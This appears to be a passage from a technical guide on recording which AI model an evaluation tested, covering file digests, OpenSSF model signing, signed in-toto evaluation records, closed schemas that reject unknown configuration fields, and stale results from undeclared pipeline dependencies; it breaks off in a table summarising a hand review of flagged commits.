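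A digest is ambiguous unless the record names the hash function. Sigstore's download page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, lists SHA-256, MD5 and BLAKE2b digests for the same file. Writing "sha256:" before the value is enough to identify the function.

The record should contain both a version string and a digest. People can remember a version string and see that 2.4 came after 2.3. They can't do either with a digest of 64 hexadecimal digits, but they can check it against the files. Version strings can also be ambiguous or inconsistent. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows the company's catalogue listing Meta's Llama 3.1 as version 2.0. Meta assigned the 3.1 and the catalogue assigned the 2.0, so someone who finds "Llama, version 2.0" in a log could easily download Llama 2 by mistake. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to checking the company's Granite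 models, tells users to install version 1.0.1 of a tool, but the command printed underneath installs 1.1.1.

Recording both also lets the team notice when they disagree. If one version string has two digests, the possible causes include:

- Somebody rebuilt or retrained the model and kept the old label, as with the grasping policy 2.3.1.
- One copy is damaged or incomplete.
- The two people hashed the same files with different settings, such as another shard size or a different list of ignored files.

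Comparing the manifests usually shows which it is. Until someone has done that, the test result belongs only to the digest in the record.

Two version strings can often share a digest harmlessly. A team may test a candidate called 2.3.1-rc2 and release the same files as 2.3.1, in which case the test result still applies. Singh and colleagues' two leaderboard entries for Aya-Vision-8B were also one checkpoint under two names. But a shared digest can also mean that the versions differ in something outside the manifest, such as the system prompt. It can also mean that the build script packaged the old checkpoint by mistake, so the release notes describe a fix that no user received.

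### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Someone who downloads a model and computes its digest needs a trustworthy value to compare it with. An attacker who can replace the model on a website can probably also replace the digest printed beside it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list malware replacing a model as one risk of downloading open models, and report that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. A publisher can guard against replacement by signing the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the manifest and whether it has changed.

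On April 4, 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature's file format as a standard that other tools can implement.

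An OMS signature is a separate file, usually called model.sig, so it works with any model format. It contains a list of the model's files with a digest for each. An envelope around the list adds one signature covering the whole list, and the outermost layer holds what a verifier needs to check that signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

To verify a model, the tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The user has to supply the expected key or identity. Sigstore's *model_signing* states that verification, unlike hashing and signing, has no sensible default settings.

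Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or without keeping a long-term key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends having the training software prove its identity to Sigstore and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't authorise.

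#### What the signature can leave out

By default, the tool signs everything in the folder except Git-related files. The publisher can exclude other files, and Sigstore's documentation uses README.md as its example. Excluding a README is reasonable, but the publisher could exclude the tokenizer the same way. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, signatures have listed the excluded files since version 1.1.0. An evaluator should read that list before relying on the signature.

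Version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the signed list. This is convenient for someone who keeps notes beside a model. It is riskier if the inference engine looks for optional files, because an extra chat template could change the model's behavior while the check still passes.

If an evaluator saves a signed statement about a test result in the model's folder, the folder's contents change and the model's signature no longer matches. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving such statements out of the signature by default, so that they could accumulate over the model's life. The change was still a draft in April 2026 because the maintainers wanted a general approach to exclusions before adding another option. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, which Bean posted under the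 username ralphbean, each statement identifies the model by its root hash. That works just as well when the statement is in another folder, so for now evaluators should probably keep statements outside the model's folder.

An evaluator who only needs the digest doesn't have to sign anything. The PyPI page for Red Hat's version of the tool, *rh model signing*, describes a "digest" command that prints a model's digest and follows the same rules about ignored files.

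#### Who uses it

NVIDIA has used the format most widely. It has signed every model that it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The other adopters are more tentative:

- IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.
- Google worked with Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets, on automatic signing at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, although it also describes the work as a prototype and an experiment.
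- Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list model signing as a technology preview.

A publisher's signature doesn't necessarily cover the files that the evaluators tested. NVIDIA signs a model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging. If a team ran its tests before the optimisation step, the signed files differ from the ones it tested. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, since an insider could alter the model in between. The early signature also helps evaluators, who can check the tested files against both signatures.

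In version 1.0 of the tool, the command-line program could fail to verify a model but still report that verification had passed and return a success exit code. An automated check would therefore have accepted altered files. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1, but the bug is a good reason to test any such check with a model that should fail. In a demonstration that is easy to copy, Red Hat signs a small Granite model, deletes config.json and confirms that verification then fails.

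### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is probably to hash only the weights, because they are the largest files and seem to be the model. Two copies with the same weights but different chat templates then look identical in the record. In robotics, a digest of the network alone would not reveal that the normalisation statistics were missing. Hashing the whole folder, and recording a reason for every exclusion, avoids both problems.

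An engineer can also mistakenly hash the pointer files that Git leaves in place of large weights. The calculation still works, but it finishes unusually fast. For this reason, IBM instructs users to download the real weight files before verifying. Recording each file's size in the manifest makes the mistake obvious, since a pointer has fewer than 200 bytes and a weight file has billions.

A digest identifies the tested model only if the engine loads the same files that were hashed. Suppose a script hashes the folder /models/current, which is a link to the latest checkpoint, and a colleague points the link at a newer checkpoint before the engine starts. The record then contains the old checkpoint's digest, although the evaluation tested the new one. The same mismatch can occur if the script hashes a local folder but the engine receives only the model's name and downloads its own copy. Sigstore's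 tool stops with an error when it encounters a link, unless the user allows links. This can be inconvenient because Hugging Face's download cache normally consists of links, but it makes the engineer decide which files to hash.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises verifying a model just before loading it into memory. It also helps to hash a read-only copy, use the digest as the folder's name and give the engine that exact path. These steps prevent accidents, but outsiders still have to trust the person who ran the test. Hashing inside secure hardware can give outsiders stronger evidence.

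Some models come with their own code. With Hugging Face's transformers library, a configuration file can name Python code in another repository, and the library downloads and runs it if the user has allowed this. The digest of the configuration file covers the name of the code but not the code itself, which its owner may later change. The engineer should copy the code into the folder before hashing, or at least specify an exact commit, and then load the model with the network disconnected to confirm that nothing is missing. Older weight formats can also contain code. Safetensors, the format in the example manifest, prevents this, as NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* mentions, but a model in that format may still come with separate Python files.

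The opposite problem is a digest that changes although the model behaves the same. Splitting two weight files into four, perhaps to stay under a website's size limit, changes the digests without changing any weights. Saving a model again with a newer version of a library can have the same effect. One solution is to hash each *tensor*, a named block of weights, together with its name, shape and number format, and then sort the results by name. The digest then doesn't depend on how the tensors are divided into files. Sigstore may support hashing individual tensors in a future release, though the project's stated reason is speed.

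Tensor digests require software that can parse the file format, and they cover only the tensors, so tokenizers and templates still need file digests. It therefore makes sense for most teams to keep the file-based M as the model's identity. After re-splitting the weights, they can compare the tensors once and record that the new files contain the same tensors as the old ones. Converting the weights to another number format is different because it can change the values.

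Using an outdated hash function is an easy mistake to avoid. MD5 still catches a damaged download, but it can't settle a dispute if someone might have deliberately made two different files with the same digest. Most Git repositories still use SHA-1 for their commits. Git now rejects files that show signs of the known attacks on SHA-1, but recording a SHA-256 manifest with the commit is a better safeguard.

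The software that checks a digest should also decide which hash functions it accepts. If it uses whatever function the record names, a dishonest developer can name a weak one such as MD5. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how Sigstore avoids this for signatures. Users choose from fixed combinations of signing method and hash function, none of which includes MD5, and the verifier reads the choice from its own configuration, not from the signed data. SHA-256 will presumably need replacing one day too. The new digests can't be calculated from the old ones, so a team that wants to update its records will also need to have kept the model files.

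## Writing the evaluation record and rejecting unknown fields

Once the evaluator has digests for the model and its settings, they can write the evaluation record. Other people's software may read it years later, so every field needs a fixed name and meaning. Problems usually start with fields that a program doesn't support. Many programs skip these fields without warning, so an evaluator can sign a record of a test that never took place.

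### The minimum record

A usable record needs at least the following, where M is again the model's digest and S the digest of the evaluated system:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject digest | M for a claim about the weights, S for a claim about the whole evaluated system |
| Version string | The label people use, such as 2.3.1 |
| Configuration digest | S |
| Harness | Commit or digest of the code that ran and scored the test |
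| Dataset | Digest of the file of test items |
| Time | Start and end of the run |
| Result | Metric, score, number of items, number of attempts and how they were combined |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, and whether they work for the developer |

Nobody can recover the settings from S alone, so the evaluator should keep the settings document with the record.

A bare score can be ambiguous. Batzner and colleagues give the example of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, and poor on a coding test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask how the evaluator combined several attempts at the same task. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, describe an agent that solves 97% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only about 34% of them three times out of three. Independent attempts with a 70% chance of success would produce both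 figures:

1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 and 0.7³ = 0.343.

A record with "3 attempts" and no rule for combining them could therefore describe the same agent as nearly perfect or as rather poor.

The recorded time should be when the test ran. In Batzner and colleagues' format, that time is optional and only the time the record was created is required. This suits a database of results that other people have already published, but an evaluator who has just run a test has no reason to leave the test time out. The format also allows a checksum of the file containing the model's individual answers, which is worth including because readers can use it to check that nobody has edited the answers since.

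### Holding the record in an in-toto statement

in-toto is an open-source framework for signed claims about software, and its general format can hold an evaluation record. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a *subject*, the list of artefacts it applies to, and a *predicate*, which holds the claim. Two further fields identify the version of the format and the type of predicate. A statement about one model could look like this, with the words in capitals standing for longer identifiers:

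```
{
  "_type": "STATEMENT-V1",
  "subject": [{"digest": {"sha256": "M"}}],
  "predicateType": "EVALUATION-RECORD-V1",
  "predicate": {
    "schemaVersion": "1.0",
    "runId": "RANDOM-ID",
    "version": "2.3.1",
    "configuration": {"sha256": "S"},
    "harness": {"gitCommit": "COMMIT"},
    "dataset": {"sha256": "DATASET-DIGEST"},
    "started": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
    "finished": "2026-10-05T11:40:00Z",
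    "result": {"metric": "accuracy", "correct": 712,
               "items": 1000, "attempts": 1},
    "evaluator": {"name": "Example Lab",
                  "relationship": "independent"}
  }
}
```

in-toto's rules match subjects purely by digest, so the record still applies if somebody renames the model. Listing both M and S as subjects would be a mistake, because the statement would then apply to each of them. Somebody who holds only the weights would find a match for a score that depended on the safeguards.

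A subject can also list digests from several hash functions, and under in-toto's rules, an artifact matches if any one of the digests does. If the evaluator lists both SHA-256 and MD5 digests and the verifier accepts both, an attacker only has to match the MD5 digest, which the evaluator can prevent by listing only SHA-256.

#### What the signature covers

The evaluator signs the statement inside an *envelope*. Google Cloud's *Grafeas v1 API* describes the arrangement: the statement becomes the envelope's payload, and a label identifies it as in-toto JSON. The signature doesn't cover the payload alone. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the full string, with a space between the parts:

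"DSSEv1", length of label, label, length of payload, payload.

Changing a digit of the score, replacing M with another digest, or relabelling the payload as another kind of document therefore invalidates the signature. The two lengths specify where the label ends and the payload begins. The signature needs no canonical form, because the envelope carries the exact bytes that the evaluator signed. S still needs a canonical form, because two people may have to compute it independently.

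The signature covers the model, settings and dataset only through their digests. If the evaluator leaves out the dataset's digest, someone could later attach the score to an easier set of questions and the signature would still verify.

A program can also sign an invalid record. The in-toto library for Go leaves all field validation to its users, so a program using it would sign a predicate with no score or a misspelt field unless the evaluator's own software checked it first.

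Some newer evaluation formats don't seem to have signatures. Wattamwar and colleagues' Evaluation Context Protocol lets evaluators question agents built with different frameworks in the same way, and it publishes schemas for the results. Its software produces reports as JSON or web pages, apparently without signing them or tying them to a digest. The agent's software supplies a name and a list of capabilities at the start of a test, so a report could easily name "support-agent" without showing which build answered. Wattamwar and colleagues call the protocol early work, and an evaluator can fill this gap by putting the report's digest in a signed in-toto statement.

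### A signed record of a setting that nobody applied

Suppose a team wants to release a compressed version of its model and sends this request to an evaluator:

```
{"model":"M","quantization":"fp8","temperature":0}
```

This compression is called *quantization*. Some engines can round sixteen-bit weights to eight bits while loading them, which leaves the files on disk, and therefore M, unchanged. The compression appears only in the request.

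The evaluator's software is a few months old and has no "quantization" field. It reads the model and the temperature, ignores the other fields and runs the test at sixteen bits. The model passes, and the software then computes a configuration digest, writes the record and signs it.

The programmer who wrote that software could have computed the digest in two obvious ways, from the raw request or from the fields the software supported, but both fail here. A is the digest of the full request, and B is the digest of the same request without the quantization field.

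| Request | Precision used | Digest of raw request | Digest of understood fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "quantization": "fp8" | 16-bit | A | B |
| Without it | 16-bit | B | B |

If the software hashes the raw request, the record contains A, the digest of a configuration that never ran. The team looks up A, finds a pass and releases an eight-bit model based on a test of a sixteen-bit model.

Hashing only the understood fields is somewhat better, because B does describe the run, but it gives two different requests the same digest. The team that asked for eight bits receives a signed result and has no reason to suspect that the evaluator ignored the setting. If the evaluator reuses old results to save money, a colleague who sends either request will get the same score back. Once a software update adds support for the field, the request that includes it will produce A and perhaps a lower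 score, and the team may spend a day looking for a change in the model that never happened.

The hash function and the signature work correctly throughout. The only outward sign might be memory use. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights at two bytes per parameter, and about 70 gigabytes at one byte.

A spelling mistake can cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator sets "max_token" to 8,000, but the field is called "max_tokens". The software skips the misspelt field and uses its default limit of, say, 1,000 tokens. Long answers are cut off and the score drops, but the settings on file show a limit of 8,000. Misspelling a required field causes less harm because the software reports it as missing, whereas for an optional field it uses the default without an error.

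### Software that skips unknown fields

Skipping is the normal behaviour in much of the software that evaluators use:

- Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, drops undefined fields by default. The programmer has to set `extra="forbid"` to make it refuse them.
- JSON Schema, a language for describing valid JSON, permits undefined fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false.
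- vLLM's server, at least in versions from 2024 and 2025, accepts unknown fields and mentions them only in its own log, which the customer of a hosting company never sees. A "quantization" field in a request has no effect, because the operator chooses the compression when starting the server.
- OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, may by default choose a provider that doesn't support one of the requested parameters, and that provider then ignores it. The option `require_parameters` limits the choice to providers that support them all.

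These defaults suit ordinary applications. A chatbot that sends an unsupported parameter usually still gives a decent answer, which its developer would prefer to an error, but an evaluator needs the error. Defaults also change between versions, so the safest check is to send each service a request with an invented field, such as `"zzz_test": 1`, and see whether it returns an error. If it returns an ordinary answer, it will probably ignore a misspelt setting too.

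### How to refuse what the software does not understand

A *closed schema* is a data format whose validator rejects any field it does not define. It would have stopped both requests above before the test began, but it needs a few other checks around it. They work best in this order:

1. Reject duplicate keys while reading the JSON. A request might contain "temperature": 0 and, further down, "temperature": 1. Python's standard reader silently keeps the last value, while other programs keep the first. A schema can't catch this, because the validator sees the data only after the reader has thrown one value away.
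2. Require a schema version and refuse any version that the software doesn't support. This catches changes in what a field means. If "timeout" was in seconds in version 1 and is in milliseconds in version 2, the name is known and the value looks valid, so a closed schema would let it through.
3. Close the schema at every level. A schema that is closed only at the top would catch "temprature" there but miss it inside a nested object called "sampling". In JSON Schema and Pydantic, the programmer has to close each object separately.
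4. Run the test, then write an *echo*, a list of the settings that the engine actually applied, including every default.
5. Compare the echo with the request, and sign only if they agree. Compute S from the echo.

Duplicate keys are a well-known cause of differences in how programs parse JSON. One program could read a signed record as a pass and another could read it as a fail, and both would find the signature valid. After an audit by the security company X41, in-toto's developers opened an issue in March 2023 titled "JSON parsing differences can make the same signature verify for different payloads".

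The echo is the hardest part to do well. Software that copies the request into the echo will report eight-bit precision whether or not anyone applied it. The software has to read the value from as close to the model as possible, for instance from the number format of the weights in memory. Batzner and colleagues' converter for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, does something similar with model names. It reads the name returned with the answers and can refine "gpt-4o-mini" in the request to "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" in the record.

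An echo also catches settings that the software recognizes but doesn't apply. Suppose the schema defines "quantization" and a request sets it to eight-bit, but the graphics card doesn't support eight-bit arithmetic, so the engine falls back to sixteen. The request passes every format check, and only the echo shows that the engine used sixteen-bit arithmetic.

People will switch off a check that wastes their time, so error messages should make mistakes quick to fix. A message like "Unknown field max_token; did you mean max_tokens?" lets the user correct the mistake in seconds. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) recommends that a validator continue after the first error and report as many errors as it can in one pass, so that the user doesn't have to resubmit after fixing each one.

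### The case for tolerance

Many engineers would find these rules too strict, and a long tradition supports their view. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, edited by Jon Postel, contained an early form of what is now called Postel's principle: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Written specifications are never perfect, so two careful programmers may read the same one differently. Their programs can still work together if both tolerate minor unexpected input.

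Accepting unknown fields also makes a format easier to extend. If an evaluator added a harmless field for the electricity a test used, every older program with a closed schema would reject the new records until somebody updated the program. in-toto's format avoids this problem. A release candidate of the specification for SLSA, a framework for describing how software was built, summarises in-toto's parsing rules. Programs that read a statement must ignore fields they don't recognise, unless the specification for that predicate type makes an exception. Incompatible changes need a new predicate type, and smaller changes must be "monotonic".

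Here, *monotonic* means that ignoring a field can turn a yes into a no, but never a no into a yes. Suppose a release gate, the check that decides whether a version can ship, requires the field `"safety_test": "pass"`. A program that ignores the field will block the release, which is inconvenient but safe. If the gate instead approves everything unless it finds `"safety_test": "fail"`, a program that ignores the field will approve a model that failed.

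Under the draft rules of AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to applications, a program must carry on if it receives a field that the protocol doesn't describe, because the sender may be using a newer version. But it must stop if a known field has an invalid value, such as a number where an identifier should be text. AG-UI's rationale is that an invalid value is a defect, and silently repairing it would hide the defect until it caused a problem that was harder to diagnose.

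Ignoring unknown fields is sensible when programs communicate live, because an unnecessary stop annoys a user. For evaluation settings, it gives the wrong result in the central example. The request for eight-bit weights did come from a newer sender, but the receiving program should have stopped instead of carrying on.

### The case against it

Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document from the Internet Architecture Board, argue that engineers have applied Postel's principle too broadly. They accept that software should survive bugs and attacks, but they object to silently accepting input that the specification doesn't cover, because the damage to compatibility builds up over time. When one program sends something slightly wrong and the others tolerate it, its developers never find out. Eventually new programs have to handle the same error to work at all.

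They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The servers were at fault, but there were so many that everyone who wrote a client had to learn about the bug and arrange the message to avoid it.

According to Thomson and Schinazi, a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, the author of a faulty new program discovers the fault at once and fixes it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and later programs have to accept the fault too. This is a good reason to make evaluation formats strict now, while they are young. An evaluator can easily loosen a strict format later, but tightening a loose one breaks the records and programs that relied on it.

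The document is limited as evidence because it concerns protocols on the open internet and depends on people being able to update their software. Support for it within the board was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted how widely the advice applies. Thomson and Schinazi also concede that the principle suits the early phase of a system's design, when getting something into use matters more than perfecting the specification. But evaluators are in a better position than most internet engineers, because a team usually controls both the program that sends the request and the one that runs the test, or at least knows whom to contact.

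Strictness can also go too far. Thomson and Schinazi give an example from BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which routes are available. The original standard required a router to reset the whole session after one invalid message. Many operators' routers did something milder, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard made that approach official. Evaluators should likewise limit how much work a rejection discards. Refusing a request before the run discards almost none, but deleting the results of a ten-hour run over one odd field would be foolish. The software can set such results aside, unsigned, until somebody has looked at them.

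A program can usually ignore a field safely if it only adds information, such as electricity use, but not if it narrows the claim. For example, a precision setting can limit the claim to the model having passed at eight bits. A program that ignores the setting turns the record into a broader claim that nobody tested. The same is true of "subset": "easy" or "safeguards": "off". In in-toto's terms, such fields are not monotonic, since ignoring one can turn a refusal into an approval.

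SLSA's specification generally tolerates unknown fields, but it recommends that verifiers reject any parameters they don't recognise among those a user can set for a build. An evaluation request consists almost entirely of parameters that a user can set.

Batzner and colleagues never edit a record once it is in their database, and handle errors through separate corrections and retractions. This preserves the history, but a release gate that reads only the original record will miss a retraction. The gate should require explicit confirmation that the result has not been withdrawn.

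### Marking the fields that must be understood

A middle way is to mark which fields a reader must understand, as security engineers have done for decades. In X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, each optional extension is flagged as critical or non-critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognize a critical extension, but it may ignore an unknown non-critical one. JOSE, a family of formats for signed JSON, has a "crit" header field that lists the extensions a reader must understand. If the reader doesn't know one of them, it must treat the signature as invalid. The list has to be inside the signed part, or an attacker could delete it.

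Liu proposes the same rule for packages of documents that AI agents produce. Software must reject an unknown mandatory extension, but it may keep an unknown optional one if the package's manifest declares that the extension doesn't affect any authoritative decision. Liu calls the proposal a candidate and has not yet compared it with existing checks, so the older certificate rules are better evidence that the idea works in practice.

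An evaluation request could use the rule like this:

```
"extensions": {
  "critical": {"quantization": "fp8"},
  "informational": {"note": "repeat after power cut"}
}
```

Outside the extensions, the schema still rejects unknown fields. Old software that doesn't support "quantization" finds it under "critical" and refuses the request, while software that doesn't support "note" continues. The signature can cover everything, but the configuration digest should leave out non-critical extensions, because otherwise every new note would make the same system look like a different one.

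This only works if the first version of the software includes the rule, because a program written before "critical" existed would skip the whole block. Somebody also has to decide which fields are critical, and they may be wrong. For example, the number of processor cores can affect the result of a test with a time limit, even though it looks merely informational. It is safer to treat a new field as critical unless someone has a reason not to, since a needless refusal wastes a few minutes and a missed setting can invalidate the result.

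Even a perfect schema checks only one document at a time. Liu describes a July 2026 release that passed every automated check although its report gave a score of 100 points and the underlying ledger supported only 60 points and a failed certificate. For an evaluation, this means checking the score in the press release or system card against the signed record, or preferably having software copy the score from that record.

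### Every Eval Ever and incomplete records

Batzner and colleagues' *Every Eval Ever* has probably the most developed public schema for evaluation results, and it is far more permissive than the rules above. Much of the difference comes from its purpose. An evaluator who is about to run a test can refuse a bad request and ask for a better one. *Every Eval Ever* mostly collects results from papers and leaderboards after the tests are over, when missing settings may be impossible to find, so rejecting incomplete records would have left it with very few results.

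Their schema rejects unknown fields at the top level, where seven of the nine fields are required. Below that level, a free-form field called "additional_details" holds anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. A common setting gets its own field only if somebody already reports it, most contributors think readers need it, and they expect others to be able to supply it. The free-form field preserves information that would otherwise be lost, but it brings back the problem of inconsistent names. One contributor may write "quantization", another "precision" and a third "quant", and a program that searches for the first will miss the others.

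Each run also gets a random identifier instead of a digest of its settings, which Batzner and colleagues call a canonical fingerprint. They don't want to assume that any fixed list of parameters identifies an evaluation. That is the right decision for their data. If two records both lack the temperature and the name of the hosting service, their fingerprints could easily match even though the tests were quite different. The drawback is that duplicates stay in the database until somebody works out which records describe the same run.

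An evaluator with complete settings can record both a configuration identifier, S, and a run identifier. Two runs of the same system at temperature 1 should share S because their configuration is the same. They need different run identifiers because the answers, and probably the scores, will differ. If the evaluator also used S as the run's name, the second result might overwrite the first.

How much information is missing depends on how one weights the rows. Almost no rows name the inference platform, but a few huge sources dominate that count. One of them, alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, supplies 71% of the runs. When each reporting format gets equal weight, an average of 27% of rows name the platform, 23% give the maximum answer length, and only 3% give the model's number of parameters.

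A closed schema also doesn't prevent inconsistent values. The database's list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Combined, they would have 1,214 runs and overtake GPT-4, which has 1,211, for second place. A fixed list of permitted names would catch the difference in hyphenation.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system partly on the same database, so their figures are not independent evidence. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outside groups reported the same combination, the outside groups filled in 16.6% of those settings and the developers filled in none, though the developers must have known them.

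Reuel and colleagues nevertheless chose a permissive standard that lets evaluators leave fields empty. They argue that a partly filled record is still useful and that requiring unpublished information would put people off, as it has with earlier reporting forms. Their argument is fair for old results but weaker for new tests, because the harness already has most of the settings and can record them automatically. However, nobody has compared strict and permissive formats, and the low fill rates don't prove that a strict one would do better, because they mainly reflect what papers and leaderboards printed.

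The evaluator can make every field in the minimum record compulsory and still accept "unknown" as a value if it comes with a reason, such as "provider does not disclose". Moghadasi and Ghaderi do this for the random seed, accepting an explicit statement that the service doesn't expose one. The release gate can then accept some unknowns and reject others. A missing seed may not matter much, but a result with "unknown" for the precision shouldn't count as a test of the eight-bit model.

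## Finding dependencies that nobody declared

Evaluations can take hours, so teams reuse stored results when nothing relevant has changed. Software compares the digests in the evaluation record with those of the current files and keeps the old score if they all match. But if the record omits an input, somebody can change that input without affecting any of the digests, and the old score will still look valid.

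### How a stale result passes every check

DVC, short for Data Version Control, is an open-source tool that runs machine learning pipelines in stages. A file called dvc.yaml gives each stage's command, the files it depends on and the files it writes. A team might define an evaluation stage like this:

```
evaluate:
  cmd: python src/evaluate.py
  deps:
    - models/model.pkl
    - data/test.csv
  metrics:
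    - scores.json
```

On the first run, DVC stores the digests of the model, the test data and the scores. On later runs, it skips the stage unless the stage's definition or a listed file has changed. Suppose evaluate.py imports a function from src/metrics.py that wrongly counts empty answers as correct. An engineer fixes the function and runs the pipeline again. The digests still match, so DVC skips the stage and scores.json keeps the old, inflated score, even though the code is now fixed.

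DVC's documentation advises that a stage's code should "ideally" read only from its listed dependencies, but nothing stops the code from reading other files.

Programs that store a model's individual answers have the same weakness. They look up each answer by a *cache key*, a value computed from selected inputs, and anything outside the key is an undeclared dependency:

- UK AISI's *Caching*, the manual page for this feature in Inspect, lists the model's name, the prompt, the settings and the active tools as parts of the key. If the name is an alias, the model behind it can change while the key stays the same. Stored answers expire after a week by default, which at least limits the damage.
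- lmms-eval's *Response Cache* describes an older cache that finds an answer by the task's name and the item's number. Somebody who rewrites the prompt but keeps the numbering gets the old answers back. The newer cache adds a digest of the task's configuration and twelve generation settings. For written answers it still uses the item's number instead of its text, so a corrected question could receive the answer to the faulty one.
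- The key in NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator is a digest of the request. If a team loads new weights on the same server and keeps the same cache folder, identical requests return the old model's answers.

### Sound declarations

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, define precisely what a complete list would be. For a test k, let D\*(k) be the smallest set of inputs whose values can change the outcome, counting code, configuration and software environment as well as data. Let D(k) be the set of inputs that somebody declared. The declaration is *sound* if

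D\*(k) ⊆ D(k),

which means that everything that can change the outcome is on the list. In the example above, D(k) contains only the model and the test data. D\*(k) also contains evaluate.py, metrics.py, and probably the versions of Python and several libraries.

Declaring too much is safe but wasteful, because a change to an irrelevant file then triggers a needless run. If the declaration is sound, reusing stored results leads to the same release decision as running every test again. This also requires that digests cover all the declared inputs, that the release gate compares them, and that the test gives the same result for the same inputs. (For tests with some randomness, applying the same statistical rule to old and new results is enough.)

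Checking digests alone cannot detect an unsound declaration. Suppose two versions of a system differ only in an undeclared input u, and the test passed on the first version but would fail on the second. A program that checks the stored result reads the record and the digests of the declared inputs. These are identical for both versions, so if the program accepts the result for the first, it must also accept it for the second. A stronger hash function or a valid signature makes no difference. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's release gate blocked eight other kinds of misuse but accepted this one.

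Hashing the entire project would detect a change to the undeclared dependency u if u was part of the project, but it wouldn't show whether the change mattered. The team would therefore have to repeat every test even after correcting a typo in a README. Finding the missing dependency requires information that isn't in the record: the code, a log of the files that a program opened, or the result of a fresh run.

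### The same problem in software builds

Undeclared dependencies have been a problem for programmers for decades. Make, a tool from the 1970s that is still widely used, saves time by rebuilding only the parts of a program whose declared dependencies have changed. *An empirical study of unspecified dependencies in make-based build systems* (Bezemer, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. The rule for app.o lists app.c and app.h, but app.h includes a third file, header.h. When somebody edits header.h, Make does not rebuild app.o.

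Bezemer and colleagues compared the declared dependencies of four large projects (GLib, OpenLDAP, Linux and Qt) with the files that their builds read and wrote. They found more than 1.2 million undeclared dependencies, which they traced to six common causes. The total overstates the problem because they count each dependency as a pair of files, and one forgotten header can affect thousands of outputs. The usual fix is to delete all the outputs and rebuild everything, which can take hours or even days for a large system.

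People are much less likely to notice an outdated score than an outdated program, because the score is still a plausible number, while the program may crash or misbehave during testing.

Approvals can go out of date in the same way. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, built a small process in Make in which a decision depended on an approval, and the approval depended on a file of rules. Make produced correct and properly supported results in 18 of 24 artificial scenarios when the rules file was declared as a dependency, and in 14 when it wasn't. Without the declaration, Make got all four ordinary changes to the rules wrong.

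Make can still miss changes to a declared file because it normally checks the file's modification time, not its contents. When the rules changed but the file kept its old timestamp, Make succeeded in only one of four scenarios. A method that compared digests succeeded in all 24 scenarios.

### A replay of 714 public pipelines

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, two independent researchers, studied how often this happens in machine learning. They collected 714 public projects that use DVC and compared each of the 38,083 commits with the one before it to work out which stages DVC would run again and which results it would reuse.

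To find results that DVC should not have reused, a program started from the script named in each stage's command and followed its imports to other files in the project, then those files' imports, and so on. It added any configuration files that the code mentioned by name. Edits to comments and formatting didn't count as changes.

DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but in 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4% to 4.5%) it reused at least one result even though the stage's code or configuration had changed. This happened at least once in 218 of the projects (31%). The 3.3% is a share of all commits, including many that could not have caused the problem, such as the 18% that changed only documentation. Among commits that changed code, the rate was 8.9%.

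Incomplete declarations were far more common than stale results. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the stages that run a Python script had at least one undeclared dependency on the project's own code, and 6% didn't declare the script itself. Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared one changes with it. A team can go for months without noticing the gap.

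Of the evaluation results that DVC reused, 4.9% were stale, compared with 2.8% for training, 2.0% for data preparation and 1.7% for everything else. This may be partly because evaluation usually comes last, so an undeclared change in the training code can make both the model and its score out of date.

#### How many of the changes mattered

A changed file doesn't always change a result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla drew 40 of the flagged commits at random and examined them by hand:

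| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Real undeclared dependency, and the change plausibly affected the output | 14 |
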